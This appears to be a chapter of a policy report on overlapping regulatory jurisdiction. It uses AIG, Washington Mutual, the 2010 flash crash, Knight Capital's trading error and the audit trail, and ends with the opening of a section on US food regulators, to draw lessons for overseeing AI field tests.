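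The evidence on agencies with concurrent authority is mixed and comes mostly from case studies. Freeman and Rossi cite Jason Marisam, who argued in 2011 that when Congress gives two agencies the same job, the most common result is that they abdicate it. But the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies have handled their overlap well in at least six cases. These cases come from a scholar's defence of overlap, so they show that it can work but not how often it does.

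### Coordination tools and their weaknesses

Freeman and Rossi think merging agencies with overlapping jurisdiction is sometimes right but can't be the general solution. Congress can rarely agree to a merger, merging may destroy expertise, and old disputes often carry on inside the new agency. Freeman and Rossi prefer to make separate agencies coordinate, and they examine several ways to do this.

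The most common way for Congress to do this is to require an agency to consult others before it acts. The American examples below run from the weakest requirement to the strongest:

1. The agency *may* consult. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has permission to consult other agencies about registering a pesticide, which it could probably do anyway.
2. It must consult. An agency planning a major project has to ask the wildlife agencies whether it would endanger a protected species. The advice isn't formally binding, but an agency that ignores it risks penalties and defeat in court.
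3. It must reply in public. The EPA has to seek the views of two other departments on its pesticide rules. If they respond within 30 days, it must publish their comments with its answer.
4. It must normally follow the advice. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses hydropower dams, can reject another agency's recommendation only if it conflicts with the law, and has to publish its reasons.
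5. It must get consent. The Secretary of the Interior can't issue rules on coal-mining waste unless the EPA agrees.

Weak duties to consult are easy to ignore, and the strongest lets one agency block another. Advice also tends to arrive too late. In the Gulf of Mexico, the agency that approved offshore drilling had apparently made its decisions before the government's ocean scientists raised their environmental concerns. The more basic problem for field tests is that a duty to consult starts when an agency proposes to act, so it does nothing about a risk that no agency is trying to address.

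Agencies can also divide the work between themselves in a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement. In a 1954 memorandum, the Food and Drug Administration and the FTC agreed that normally only one of them would act against any given company over prescription drug advertising. Such agreements are quick to write and easy to change, but courts generally can't enforce them, many are never published, and agencies may neglect them for years.

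Permits for power lines across federal land show how shared authority can go wrong. In 2005 Congress, frustrated by slow permits, told the Department of Energy to coordinate them. The next year, the department and eight other agencies signed an agreement that put the department in charge. Little changed, and applicants still had to go from one agency to the next. In 2009 the nine agencies signed a new agreement with deadlines and a single shared record. It gave the lead to the departments that manage the land, and to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission for other projects.

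The first agreement also had a lead agency, so naming one was clearly not enough. Unlike the Department of Energy, the new lead agencies controlled the land the lines would cross. Freeman and Rossi regard the second agreement as a real improvement, though they wrote only about two years after the agencies signed it.

A joint rule is a single regulation that two or more agencies write and issue together. It binds them more firmly because courts can review it and the agencies can't quietly abandon it. The best-known example covers cars. In 2009 the EPA was about to limit greenhouse gases in grams per mile, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration set fuel economy standards in miles per gallon. California had its own limits, which 13 other states had adopted. The two federal agencies formed joint technical teams, whose staff often met daily, and agreed on matching standards and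 a single set of reporting requirements. Each agency kept its own computer model, but review by the other agency's experts improved both.

That took a great deal of work and a push from the president. Joint rules are also unusual, making up 139 of the 3,572 federal rules in 2010, or 3.9%. Even a good joint rule settles only what companies must do. Unless the agencies add a clause on who responds to an incident, each can still wait for the other to act.

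When agencies disagree strongly, Freeman and Rossi think a higher authority has to decide. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council partly to settle disputes between financial regulators. For most other fields, the natural candidate is the White House, because voters hold the president responsible when agencies fail. White House arrangements are easy to set up and to drop. President Carter created a council in 1978 to keep federal regulations from conflicting, and it disbanded after Ronald Reagan took office.

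## AIG and the banking supervisor that did not watch its derivatives

Before 2008, each American financial regulator supervised its own kind of firm, and none was responsible for watching for risks that no single regulator covered. The near-collapse of American International Group (AIG) did much to change that. AIG was an insurance group that had about $1 trillion in assets and operated in 130 countries. Regulators in more than 100 countries supervised parts of it, and an American agency supervised the whole group. Yet AIG promised to cover hundreds of billions of dollars of other people's debts without setting money aside, and the US government had to rescue it in September 2008.

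### How AIG ran out of cash

AIG made these promises through credit default swaps, which work much like insurance on a bond. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller covers the buyer's loss if the bond's issuer doesn't pay. A unit called AIG Financial Products, which held about a tenth of the group's assets, sold the swaps. The parent company, which had the highest possible credit rating until 2005, guaranteed them.

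By the end of 2007 the unit's swaps covered $527 billion of debt, as McDonald and Paulson report in *AIG in Hindsight* (2015). Most did little harm, but the worst losses came from $78 billion of swaps on securities that banks had assembled from many kinds of loans, a large share of them mortgages. AIG covered only the safest slices, so it would owe nothing until losses had used up the riskier ones. In December 2005 the unit decided to stop selling these swaps because mortgage lenders were lowering their standards, but it kept the ones it had already sold.

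A swap can drain the seller's cash even if no bond defaults. Many of AIG's contracts required it to hand over collateral, money that the buyer holds as security, when the insured bond lost value. Suppose AIG has insured a $1 billion bond. It owes no collateral for the first $40 million of lost value, or 4% of the bond, as long as it keeps a high credit rating. The amounts below are in millions of dollars.

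| What happens | Total fall in the bond's value | Total collateral required | New cash due |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG sells the swap | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The bond's price falls by 5% | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| The price falls further, to 15% below its starting level | 150 | 110 | 100 |
| Rating agencies downgrade AIG, which ends the 4% allowance | 150 | 150 | 40 |

The bond's issuer has made every payment on time, but AIG has still had to find $150 million. AIG would get the money back if the price recovered, but it needs the cash now. The downgrade is especially dangerous because it can affect many contracts on the same day, when the company is probably short of money.

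AIG's contracts with Goldman Sachs had a 4% allowance of this kind. On Friday 12 September 2008, buyers of the mortgage-related swaps were demanding $23.4 billion in total, and AIG had handed over $18.9 billion. On Monday all three main rating agencies downgraded AIG. Demands rose to $32 billion, leaving AIG $12.4 billion short.

AIG was losing cash in another business too. Its life insurers lent bonds to banks in return for cash, most of which AIG invested in securities exposed to mortgages and property prices. When the banks wanted their cash back, AIG couldn't sell those securities at an acceptable price. The life insurers lost about $21 billion this way in 2008, while AIG lost $28.6 billion on the swaps.

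### Who supervised AIG

State regulators, led by New York and Pennsylvania, supervised AIG's American insurance companies. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a Treasury bureau, oversaw thrifts, which are savings banks that mainly make home loans. It also supervised AIG's parent company, and through it the group as a whole, because AIG owned a thrift it had opened in 2000. The thrift held $1.1 billion in assets, only about a tenth of one percent of the group's total.

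No agency regulated the swaps themselves. Born, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) from 1996 to 1999, had warned about unregulated derivatives, which include swaps (Born, 2013). The CFTC's proposal to look into the market then met opposition, a 1999 report by a presidential working group recommended deregulation, and Congress deregulated swaps in the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000 (Greenberger, 2010).

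Congress later set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. *September 2008*, the chapter on AIG in the commission's final report, notes that deregulation also barred state insurance supervisors from regulating AIG's swaps, even though the swaps closely resembled insurance. Insurance rules would have required AIG to hold adequate reserves against the swaps.

OTS's mandate appears to have covered the firm but not its risky activity, though OTS officials disagreed about what they could have done.

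### What OTS knew and did

In the *Statement of Michael E. Finn* (2010), an OTS regional director told a congressional panel that the law gave his agency authority over parent companies mainly to protect their thrifts. Financial Products had never done business with AIG's thrift, so on this view OTS had little reason to study the swaps. But Finn also said that OTS could examine a parent company and its subsidiaries, and OTS examiners did review Financial Products.

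A European Union directive required foreign financial groups operating in Europe to have a home-country supervisor for the whole group. OTS lobbied to be accepted as AIG's, and promised continuous on-site reviews of the company and its subsidiaries. The European side recognised OTS's supervision as equivalent to its own in January 2007. According to Finn, the recognition gave OTS no extra powers under American law. Even so, OTS's promise may have given European supervisors a reason to look less closely themselves.

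OTS's reviews found weaknesses in how Financial Products managed credit risk and tested its positions against bad outcomes, and the agency told AIG's board about them in March 2006. In early 2007, as the mortgage market worsened, it recommended that AIG recheck the assumptions in its models.

That July, a week before Goldman Sachs first demanded collateral, OTS did a limited review of the swaps. It concluded that the risk was too small to measure and postponed a fuller review, citing limited time and staff. OTS evidently could be firm with AIG about a business it understood. A month earlier, it had taken formal action against AIG's small thrift over its mortgage lending and required AIG to set aside $128 million to help borrowers.

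In March 2008 OTS lowered its rating of AIG. Its letter to the company, quoted in Claims Journal's *AIG Had Early Warning from Government Regulators on Risk, Says House Chairman* (2008), criticised AIG's oversight of Financial Products for lacking "independence, transparency, and granularity". Yet in August OTS told the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that it was "generally comfortable" with AIG's supply of cash, and the New York Fed disagreed.

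OTS began an in-depth review of the swaps in September, ten days before AIG asked for a rescue, and finished it more than a month after the company failed. John Reich, a former director of OTS, told the commission that as late as September he had "no clue" how much AIG might owe on the swaps.

On 16 September the New York Fed agreed to lend AIG $85 billion, and the government took a stake of about 80%. That wasn't enough, and the assistance available eventually reached $182.3 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Assistance for AIG* puts peak disbursements at $141.8 billion, in April 2009. AIG repaid its loans, and the programme ended in 2013.

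### Jurisdiction or competence?

The commission concluded that deregulation had made AIG's failure possible. It also concluded that OTS lacked the ability to supervise such a large and complex company and didn't understand its own responsibilities.

One can also argue that jurisdiction hardly mattered. Some of the best evidence comes from a March 2009 hearing of the House Committee on Financial Services, published as *American International Group's Impact on the Global Economy* (2009). Scott Polakoff, then the acting director of OTS, told the committee that OTS should have stopped the swaps business in 2004, and he did not claim that it had lacked the authority. He said its examiners had understood AIG's models, but the models had not captured the risk that AIG would run out of cash, and the examiners had missed it too.

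McDonald and Paulson followed AIG's mortgage investments until October 2014 and found that some lost part of their principal. Polakoff had stressed that the insured securities had caused no actual credit losses by the end of 2008, which made the problem look like a temporary shortage of cash. An examiner who checked only whether AIG had enough cash to get through a bad month would have missed part of the risk.

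AIG's bond lending also supports the view that competence mattered more. State regulators clearly had authority over the life insurers, which still lost $21 billion. Joel Ario, Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, called state regulation "the success story" at the same hearing and blamed the swaps for turning a manageable lending problem into a run. Yet McDonald and Paulson calculate that without rescue money, eight of AIG's eleven largest life insurers would have ended 2008 with negative regulatory capital.

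Peter Wallison, who dissented from the commission's report, wrote that the commission had never found evidence that unregulated derivatives contributed significantly to the crisis, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2011). But his objection concerns the causes of the crisis as a whole, and a contract can ruin one company without causing a general panic.

In AIG's case, incompetence explains more of what OTS did than jurisdiction does. OTS examiners could legally have added up the swaps and asked what a downgrade would do, and AIG had disclosed the total amount in its annual reports. But jurisdiction affects competence, because an agency created to supervise savings banks mostly hires people who know savings banks. Even excellent examiners would have had no capital or collateral rules for swaps to enforce. Reich, comparing his agency to "a gnat on an elephant", told the commission that OTS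 could not supervise all of AIG.

An agency put in charge of AI field tests could fail in the same way.

### Washington Mutual and the backup supervisor

Washington Mutual (WaMu), a mortgage lender with more than $300 billion in assets, was the largest thrift that OTS supervised. OTS knew the business and had full authority over it, so neither an unclear mandate nor an unfamiliar product explains what happened at WaMu.

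WaMu had a second federal supervisor, the FDIC, which insured its deposits and would have to pay customers if the bank failed. The FDIC therefore had backup authority to examine the bank and step in if the main supervisor did too little. Martin Landau recommended this kind of redundancy.

OTS examiners found more than 500 serious deficiencies at WaMu between 2004 and 2008, according to The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision* (2011). The bank repeatedly promised to fix its problems and didn't. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011) found that OTS took no enforcement action to force it to fix them until the bank was losing billions of dollars.

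OTS also obstructed the FDIC, which wanted to read WaMu's loan files to judge how risky the loans were and what to charge for insuring the deposits. In September 2006 OTS refused and told the FDIC to rely on the findings of OTS's own examiners. *PART 8* (2011), an online copy of part of the Senate report, quotes a senior FDIC official's reaction: "The OTS must really be afraid of what we might come across".

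A backup supervisor that sees only the main supervisor's conclusions will tend to repeat that supervisor's mistakes. The FDIC could still have pressed its case harder, although the director of OTS sat on the FDIC's five-member board. The Los Angeles Times' *Regulators did little to halt reckless practices at WaMu* (2010) reports that investigators criticised both agencies, but OTS more severely.

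WaMu's collapse on 25 September 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history. JPMorgan Chase bought its banking business, which saved the insurance fund from a potentially very large loss.

### Fees and the choice of supervisor

OTS funded itself with fees from the firms it supervised. WaMu's fees alone covered 12–15% of the agency's budget, according to an opening statement by Senator Carl Levin published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. OTS would have lost that money if WaMu had left.

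WaMu could have left OTS, because American banks can choose among several kinds of charter, the licence to operate as a bank, and each kind has its own supervisor. Countrywide, one of the country's largest mortgage lenders, changed charters in 2007, moving from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, to OTS. An agency therefore has a reason to keep its firms happy, especially the large ones. If it is strict, a firm may move to a more lenient agency, which then collects the firm's fees and supervises it.

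The fees gave OTS a motive to be lenient, but they don't prove that it acted on that motive. Senate investigators had more direct evidence of the agency's attitude. They found that regulators treated banks as constituents, and they published an apologetic email from OTS's director to WaMu's chief executive. Still, leniency can have causes other than self-interest, and Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the self-interest explanation among state bank supervisors.

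AIG's motive is harder to judge. The commission concluded that AIG had selected a weak regulator, and OTS supervision certainly suited the company. But a thrift charter was also a practical way for an insurance company to own a savings bank, and AIG may have chosen it mainly for that reason.

### The investment banks' voluntary programme

The European directive that led OTS to seek a bigger role at AIG also affected Wall Street's investment banks. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervised their brokerage businesses but had no legal power to supervise their parent companies. In 2004 it created a voluntary programme called Consolidated Supervised Entities. Firms that joined let the SEC examine the whole group. In return, they could use their own risk models to calculate how much capital their brokerage businesses needed. Joining also satisfied the European requirement.

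Five large investment banks joined the programme: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. The SEC's inspector general later found that staff had noticed Bear Stearns' heavy borrowing and its concentration in mortgage securities but had not made it reduce either. Bear Stearns met the programme's capital and liquidity requirements and still collapsed in March 2008.

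The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme on 26 September 2008, saying that "voluntary regulation does not work". He explained that the firms' freedom to withdraw had weakened the programme's authority from the start. By then it also had no firms left to supervise. Lehman was bankrupt, Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch had found buyers, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had become bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve.

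Cox's explanation is partly convincing, and the White House accord on AI has the weakness he describes. But WaMu failed despite compulsory supervision, and the SEC's staff did not act on problems they had already seen. A legal power to give orders would have helped only if the staff had been willing to use it.

### What Congress repaired

In July 2010, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which abolished OTS and divided its work among three existing agencies. The OCC took over federal thrifts, the FDIC took over state-chartered ones, and the Federal Reserve took over their parent companies. The Federal Reserve would now be the overall supervisor of an insurance group that owned a small thrift.

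The act also brought swaps under regulation but split them between the SEC and the CFTC. The SEC oversees credit default swaps on a single company's debt, while the CFTC oversees those on a broad index of companies. The two agencies already had to manage a similar boundary in trading.

New rules for swaps dealt more directly with what went wrong at AIG. Many standard swaps must now go through a clearing house, which stands between buyer and seller and collects collateral as prices change. Regulators also set collateral requirements for many of the rest. These rules would make it much harder for a large seller to build up obligations over years without posting any collateral.

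In July 2010, banking regulators separately signed a new agreement on backup supervision that gave the FDIC better access to large banks it did not directly supervise. At WaMu, the FDIC had depended on OTS's cooperation to see the files.

### The council that looks for gaps

The Dodd-Frank Act also created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), which brings the heads of the financial agencies together under the Treasury secretary. The council is responsible for identifying threats to the financial system, including those that no single agency covers, and can recommend that an agency tighten its rules. By a two-thirds vote that includes the Treasury secretary, it can also place a large financial company that isn't a bank under Federal Reserve supervision. With this power, the council could have dealt with a company like AIG before a crisis.

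The council used that power on AIG, GE Capital and Prudential in 2013 and on MetLife in 2014. GE Capital sold much of its business and left supervision in 2016. MetLife won in court the same year, when a judge ruled that the council had failed to consider the cost of its decision or properly assess how likely the company was to get into financial trouble. The council released AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018, leaving no company under this kind of supervision.

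GE Capital's case can count as a success, since the company became smaller and safer. The council also pressed the SEC in 2012 over money market funds, which had suffered a run in 2008, and the SEC tightened its rules two years later. But the council can't order an agency to adopt a recommendation, and its strongest power has been slow to use and fairly easy to undo.

The council's priorities have also changed with the administration. In December 2025 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that the council would focus more on economic growth and regulatory burdens. At a closed meeting on 29 September 2026, the banking agencies described their efforts to simplify supervision, and Treasury staff reported that the financial system remained resilient. *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) puts the council's approved 2027 budget at about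 $9.3 million, which also pays for the office of its independent insurance expert. That is enough to bring the regulators together regularly, but the council still depends largely on its members to examine companies and notice risks.

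## Faulty trading software in live markets, 2010 and 2012

Two of the council's members, the SEC and the CFTC, share oversight of American trading. The flash crash of 6 May 2010 involved both agencies' jurisdictions, because an automated sale in the futures market helped to bring down share prices within minutes. An error at the brokerage firm Knight Capital on 1 August 2012 fell within the SEC's jurisdiction alone. In both episodes, though neither was a test, software acted on a live public system faster than anyone could work out what was going wrong.

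### Why shares and futures have different regulators

The SEC has overseen shares, which give part-ownership of a company, since 1934. A future is a contract to buy or sell something at an agreed price on a set date. Farmers and grain merchants have long used futures to fix crop prices in advance, and an agency within the Department of Agriculture oversaw futures before Congress created the CFTC in 1974.

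In 1982 exchanges introduced futures on share indexes, which blurred this division. One such future, the E-mini, tracks the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies. An investor who fears a fall in the market can sell E-minis instead of selling hundreds of different shares. The E-mini's value depends entirely on shares, but the CFTC oversees it because it is a future. The chairmen of the SEC and the CFTC agreed in 1981 that the CFTC would oversee index futures, and Congress then wrote this into law. The agriculture committees in Congress still oversee the CFTC, and they would lose an agency if it merged with the SEC.

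The price of the E-mini can't drift far from the price of the shares. If the E-mini becomes cheaper, traders called arbitrageurs buy it, sell the shares and keep the difference. This pulls the two prices back together, but it also carries a shock from one market to the other.

### How a sale of futures reached the share market

Investors were already nervous on 6 May about economic news from Europe. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall. It used an algorithm that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

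*Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (Marron, 2010) explains why this was dangerous. Suppose the market trades 10,000 contracts in one minute, so the algorithm sells 900 in the next. If short-term traders buy those contracts and quickly resell them to each other, total trading might rise to 30,000 contracts a minute. The algorithm then sells 2,700, although no new long-term buyer has appeared.

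CFTC and SEC staff reconstructed the crash in a joint report. The worst minutes went roughly as follows, with many of the details in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*:

1. From 2:41 to 2:44, the fund's algorithm, high-frequency traders (firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second) and others were all selling. The E-mini fell about 3%. Arbitrageurs bought futures and sold shares, and a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 also fell about 3%.
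2. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total. They mostly passed the same contracts back and forth, and bought only about 200 more than they sold.
3. At 2:45:28, safety software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price began to rise.
4. Individual shares kept falling. Many of the firms that normally stand ready to trade them had systems that paused after sudden price moves, and some firms withdrew while their staff investigated. With few serious offers left, some orders met "stub quotes", token prices such as a penny or $100,000 that dealers posted without expecting anyone to accept them.

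At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, on the day. Most prices had recovered by 3:00 p.m. By then, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities had gone through at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 p.m. levels, and the exchanges later cancelled those trades.

When a single firm's system paused, the pause protected that firm but left fewer offers for everyone else. The five-second stop in Chicago applied to every E-mini trader at once, and the price began to recover immediately afterwards, though it might have done so anyway.

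### What neither agency could see alone

The CFTC could trace the futures sale, and the SEC could obtain records of the share trades. The arbitrageurs connected the two markets, so neither agency could follow the whole chain of trades from its own data.

The SEC also lacked complete data on the markets it oversaw. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes the older data sources, which included separate records for different markets and a system for requesting trading data from brokers. That system covered completed trades but not orders that a trader had changed or cancelled. Combining the sources was slow and prone to error.

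SEC and CFTC staff published preliminary findings 12 days after the crash. *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler* (2010) announced the full report on 1 October, almost five months after the crash. Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010) reported that the SEC analysed data on more than 19 billion shares and price quotes for over 7,800 securities, but found the preliminary report "not very illuminating" because it offered six working hypotheses.

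The agencies cooperated after the crash, which was too public for either to leave to the other, and produced a joint account of it. Before the crash, neither had a combined view of the two markets.

### The dispute over the cause

The Chicago exchange objected that the fund's 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3% of that day's E-mini trading, and less than 9% during the sale. The data company Nanex blamed traders who tried to slow their competitors by flooding exchanges with orders. High-frequency traders seem to have behaved much as they had on the three previous days, but their usual strategy made the fall worse because they competed with the fund to sell. Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit".

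In April 2015 American prosecutors announced charges against Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. They accused him of spoofing, or placing orders he intended to cancel, to mislead other traders about supply or demand. On 6 May 2010 his program kept large sell orders in the market for over two hours. The CFTC estimated that these orders made up 20–29% of the sell orders waiting there. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention.

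His plea didn't establish what caused the crash. He had switched the program off a few minutes before the steepest part of the fall, and he had used similar methods on many days without a crash. His orders may have made a fragile market worse, which is compatible with the joint report's account of the fund's sale.

Sarao traded futures, which were plainly the CFTC's responsibility, and the evidence was in futures records, so split jurisdiction doesn't explain why it took five years to charge him. A whistleblower who had studied the data brought him to the authorities' attention. Combined records would have done little to expose him unless someone had also looked for suspicious cancellations.

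### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was due to start a new programme for small investors' orders, and Knight updated its order router to take part. The router divided each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them out to be filled.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the error back nine years. Knight's router contained an old function called Power Peg, which counted the shares traded and stopped once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the software without retesting Power Peg, which could no longer stop when an order was complete.

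The 2012 update reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. The setting would now switch on the new function instead, and reusing it was safe only if Knight had removed the old code from every server. Knight installed the update in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No one checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending staff emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

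Then 212 customer orders reached the eighth server. For each one, the old code kept sending new orders, however many shares it had already traded. Staff tried to find the fault while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused Power Peg to start on those as well.

Knight stopped the orders after about 45 minutes. By then it had made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving 397 million shares. It held about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million. *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (Los Angeles Times, 2013) reports that the loss nearly bankrupted the firm. Knight merged with a rival the year after the loss.

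Some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

### The market access rule

Knight had broken a rule that the SEC adopted in November 2010, six months after the flash crash. Only certain firms, mostly brokers, can connect directly to an American exchange. Before the rule, some brokers let customers send orders to the exchange under the broker's identity without checking the orders first. If a customer's program went wrong, the customer, its software supplier and the broker could blame one another.

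The market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, puts the duty on the broker whose connection carries the order. It applies to the broker's own trading as well as to its customers', whoever wrote the software. The broker must:

- block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, before they reach the market
- block orders with an obviously wrong price or size, and apparent duplicates
- keep these controls under its own direct and exclusive control
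- review the controls regularly, with a yearly certification by its chief executive

A broker can't meet the rule by accepting a customer's assurance that its software is safe. It can assign some checks for compliance with trading rules to a customer that is also a registered broker, but it must control the financial limits itself.

This made it fairly simple to hold Knight responsible. The SEC had to show that Knight's controls were not "reasonably designed" to manage the risk. It didn't have to prove that anyone meant to send the orders, or decide whether the technician, the programmers or their managers were most at fault. In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. However, Knight had written the software and owned the connection, so the case provides little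 evidence of how well the rule works when those belong to different firms.

The rule had applied to Knight for more than a year before the accident. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed its controls in 2011 and concluded that they were adequate. But the staff had mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router failed. Knight checked orders before they entered the router but had no adequate check on the orders leaving it.

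Its financial limits had a similar weakness. The unwanted shares built up in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop further orders. Staff had to notice the problem on a monitoring screen that didn't show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

Knight had also had a warning in October 2011. After a weekend disaster-recovery exercise, a trading desk kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and the automated quotes it generated from that data cost Knight nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed the system involved but didn't ask whether similar errors could occur in other systems.

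The rule didn't require the SEC to approve a broker's controls before the broker connected, so Knight was largely responsible for judging its own. A larger fine would probably not have helped, since Knight already stood to lose far more from an accident than the SEC later made it pay, and its managers didn't know the controls were inadequate. An outside examiner might have found the weakness, and the settlement required Knight to hire an independent consultant to review its software development, trading limits and incident response. The SEC thought even a simple second check of the update could have prevented the loss.

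### Automatic halts

Since 1988, American exchanges have had market-wide circuit breakers, which stop trading after a large fall. In 2010 the lowest threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow, and a fall of that size would not have stopped trading after 2:30 p.m. The flash crash was both too small and too late in the day to trigger a halt.

In *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*, Chilton called for "deep breath mechanisms" that would give markets time to recover. In June 2010, well before the full report, exchanges began pausing trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 share whose price moved 10% within five minutes. They later extended the pauses to other shares. The SEC also banned stub quotes from 6 December, according to WatersTechnology's *SEC Bans Stub Quotes*.

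Exchanges began replacing the single-share pauses in 2013 with a system called limit up–limit down. It blocks trades outside a price band around a share's recent average, and pauses the share for five minutes if trading doesn't return to normal within 15 seconds. The thresholds for market-wide halts also changed, to falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500. Futures on the index stop trading when the share market does. Market-wide halts stopped trading on four days in March 2020, early in the pandemic.

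Price-based halts offered only limited protection against Knight's error. The single-share pauses of 2012 didn't start until 9:45, 15 minutes after the market opened, and many of the affected shares never moved far enough to trigger one. Such halts can miss millions of mistaken orders if they go through at fairly ordinary prices, so brokers also need their own halts. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* recommends that brokers be able to stop a system when the system itself starts behaving abnormally.

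Too many halts can also cause trouble. On 24 August 2015, exchanges paused individual securities almost 1,300 times. Many of the paused securities were funds that hold a basket of shares, and traders struggled to value the funds while some of those shares weren't trading normally.

### The consolidated audit trail

On 11 July 2012, three weeks before Knight's accident, the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, to build a single record of orders across the markets for shares and share options. This record, the consolidated audit trail, links each order to its later changes, cancellations and trades, even if the order passes through several brokers and exchanges.

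The SEC approved the plan in November 2016. The exchanges missed their first reporting deadline a year later, and in 2019 they replaced the contractor building the system with FINRA. They declared the trail complete in July 2024, twelve years after the SEC's order and fourteen after the crash.

In 2016 the SEC estimated that the audit trail would cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The exchanges' initial budget for 2025 was more than $248 million. After cuts, the 2026 budget was about $156 million, still almost three times the estimate. SIFMA's *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* (2026) blames the funding arrangements and governance for the overruns. SIFMA represents brokers, who help pay for the trail, so it has an interest in this argument. Growth in trading explains the overruns at least as well, since the plan projected about 14.6 trillion records a year and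 the system handled 154 trillion events in 2024.

The parties have also fought over who should pay for the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's funding model, mainly because the agency hadn't justified letting exchanges pass their share on to brokers. According to findknowdo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*, the temporary replacement splits the CAT fee for each trade equally among the exchange or FINRA, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker.

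On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail and pay for it with money from Congress. Exchanges and brokers would report directly to the agency or to a body it chose. This would move responsibility from a group of exchanges to one federal regulator (Randall, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, 2026). Twenty-nine exchanges and associations would hand over control, and the public can comment until 25 January 2027 (Legis1, *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data*, 2026). Firms would have to keep most of their trading clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time standards. That is accurate enough to reconstruct most events, but high-frequency traders can send many orders in that time.

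The trail has important limits as a safeguard. Katten's *A Leaner CAT for 2026* cites the trail's operators, who describe it as a historical record and not a real-time system, so it can help explain a crash but not stop one. In January 2026 the SEC removed the requirement to collect customers' personal details over privacy and security concerns. Investigators can still follow one customer's trades across brokers but must ask a broker for the name. The trail also leaves out futures. If the crash of 6 May 2010 happened again, the SEC could trace the fall in shares much faster, but it would still need the CFTC's data to connect that fall with the futures sale that preceded it.

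### Coordination between the SEC and the CFTC

The two agencies held a joint roundtable on aligning their rules in September 2025 and signed a memorandum of understanding on 11 March 2026. The SEC's fact sheet (2026) describes an agreement to share data about a specific incident on request, train staff in each other's work and, where practicable, give advance notice of matters that affect the other agency. According to Foley (2026), the agencies also plan to coordinate surveillance and examinations across their markets.

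According to Sidley's *US CFTC and SEC Enter Into Historic Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), the first concrete result was a joint interpretation on crypto-assets, issued six days later. In May the SEC signed a separate agreement to share information with the National Futures Association, the derivatives industry's self-regulatory body.

Sharing data on request could shorten an investigation like the one in 2010, but the SEC or the CFTC must first know that something in the other's market warrants a request. The two agencies signed an earlier memorandum on cooperation in March 2008, two years before the flash crash.

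## Eggs and cultivated meat between two American food regulators

In 2010, staff of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) saw signs of trouble at an Iowa egg producer before the company recalled its eggs. They never told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which was responsible for the barns. In 2019, the two agencies tried to divide responsibility for meat grown from animal cells before anyone was selling it.

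### How the law divides food

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. According to GAO's *Food Safety* (2026), the FDA oversees almost 80% of the American food supply, including fruit, vegetables, dairy products and most seafood. USDA oversees meat, poultry, processed egg products and catfish.

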